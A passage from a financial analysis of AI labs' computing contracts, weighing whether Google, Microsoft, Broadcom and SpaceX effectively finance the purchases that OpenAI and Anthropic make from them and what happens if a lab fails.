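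The purest example of supplier financing in Anthropic's contracts comes from Broadcom, a chip company, rather than Google or Microsoft. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes as rent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe $1.31 billion after three years, and Broadcom would not yet have received any cash for that rent.

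### Money invested against money received

One way to test the charge is to compare what each supplier has invested with what the lab buys from it.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's investment | Lab's purchases or minimum commitment | Investment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, all investment since 2019 | $11.9 billion | $34.1 billion, July 2025 to September 2026 | 35% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 to June 2026 | $0.3 billion | About $20 billion (estimate) | 1.5% |
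| Google and Anthropic | $10.0 billion, with up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 | 8% to 25% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion, 2026 to 2033 | Up to 11% |

The charge fits Microsoft and OpenAI poorly today. It would have been much stronger in the early years, when Microsoft was putting billions into a company with little revenue. OpenAI now buys more from Microsoft in four months than Microsoft has invested in it in seven years. Microsoft also finances OpenAI by waiting for payment, though only until the bills are paid. This credit matters more than new investment, since OpenAI's unpaid bills in June came to $6.0 billion, twenty times what Microsoft had invested in the preceding nine months.

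The charge fits Google and Anthropic better, at least over a short period. Google's $10.0 billion would cover the first seven months of payments at the average rate, so someone who looked only at 2026 could conclude that Google had financed most of what it sold to Anthropic. Over the whole contract, however, the $10.0 billion is only 8% of the minimum that Anthropic must pay by 2033.

Microsoft's deal with Anthropic began the same way. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's minimum purchase has since risen to $44.9 billion. The full $5 billion would cover about nine months of those purchases.

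The table leaves out Google's earlier investments and the shares Google and Microsoft bought in November. Alongside its public offering that month, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven suppliers, including those two. If all seven had bought equal amounts, each would have paid $3.7 billion. Google's investment would then be at least 11% of its minimum, and Microsoft's up to 19%. The actual split is not public, and a larger purchase by either company would raise its percentage.

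Google's promise of up to $20 billion more depends partly on Anthropic's revenue reaching certain targets, and Google can postpone the money if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic had not drawn any of it by the end of June. The revenue targets weaken the charge that Google is inventing demand, because Anthropic has to find customers first. But they also mean Anthropic might lose access to the money just when it is struggling to pay Google.

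### Who else pays for the computing?

Comparing investments with purchases cannot show which money paid for what. Anthropic pools its money, so it might pay an engineer with Google's investment and pay Google with revenue from customers. It is more useful to ask whether the labs could have paid without their suppliers' money.

Anthropic could almost certainly pay for its computing. Its revenue in the September quarter exceeded its computing and infrastructure costs by $7.1 billion. According to Blake, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the time it filed its prospectus, and Google's $10.0 billion was about 7% of that. In November suppliers provided 22% of the money Anthropic received from its share sales, and the other investors paid the same price per share.

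Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own suppliers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy its models for their own use or products. Nearly half of its sales go through cloud companies, which take a fee, but most of the buyers are probably other businesses.

OpenAI has a weaker case. Revenue covered just under half of its adjusted costs in the September quarter, and the rest had to come from savings, lenders or investors. It does have more than 100 million paying users, and businesses now provide about half of its revenue.

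Microsoft's $207 million gain on its stake can be used to estimate how much OpenAI received from investors. If Microsoft was entitled to 25% of OpenAI's net assets and paid tax at 20%, the gain suggests that those assets rose by about $1.0 billion. Since OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, it would have needed about $12 billion from other sources for its net assets to rise that much. Most of that probably came from new investment, and very little of it can have come from Microsoft unless Microsoft suddenly began investing much faster. The estimate is rough because OpenAI may also have had gains on its own investments.

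So the charge that Microsoft and Google are buying their own products through the labs is mostly wrong. Money from outside investors makes the sales more genuine, but a better criticism is that the sales depend on those investors' confidence. They finance the labs because they expect AI to keep growing, and they judge that growth partly by cloud revenue that their own money helps to create. If they lost confidence, the labs would have less to spend, cloud growth would slow, and the slowdown would seem to confirm their doubts.

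### Could the suppliers rent the capacity to someone else?

Defenders of the contracts also argue that Google and Microsoft could find other customers for the computing capacity if a lab failed. They probably could at present. Both companies say demand exceeds supply, Alphabet is paying SpaceX for extra chips, and Meta has been negotiating for large amounts of TPU capacity.

Replacing the contracts at their full size would be harder. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion of AI computing and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). All other buyers on the list total about $168 billion, less than OpenAI's $250 billion order with Azure. The list overstates the labs' firm commitments because it counts some contracts at their maximum value. It also omits customers who rent by the hour without a long contract, but no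 other buyer has yet signed for anything close to what either lab has.

The labs own little of the equipment. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, the companies that own the buildings and chips would have to find new tenants or take the loss.

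Some of Anthropic's suppliers face more risk than others. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX's AI business are worth up to $120.5 billion, and its payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In a mild downturn, Anthropic would probably cancel these contracts first and keep paying the minimums it owes Google and Microsoft. Canceling would save about $37 billion a year, slightly more than its minimum payments to the three cloud companies, which average $34 billion a year.

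But the cancelled chips would return to the market, and SpaceX would want to rent them to new customers. Google and Microsoft would keep Anthropic's payments but face more competition for other customers. OpenAI's contracts are harder to judge because most of their cancellation terms are not public.

If a lab failed because demand for AI had fallen, new tenants would also pay less. In the invented server example at the start, a 25% fall in rent wiped out the profit.
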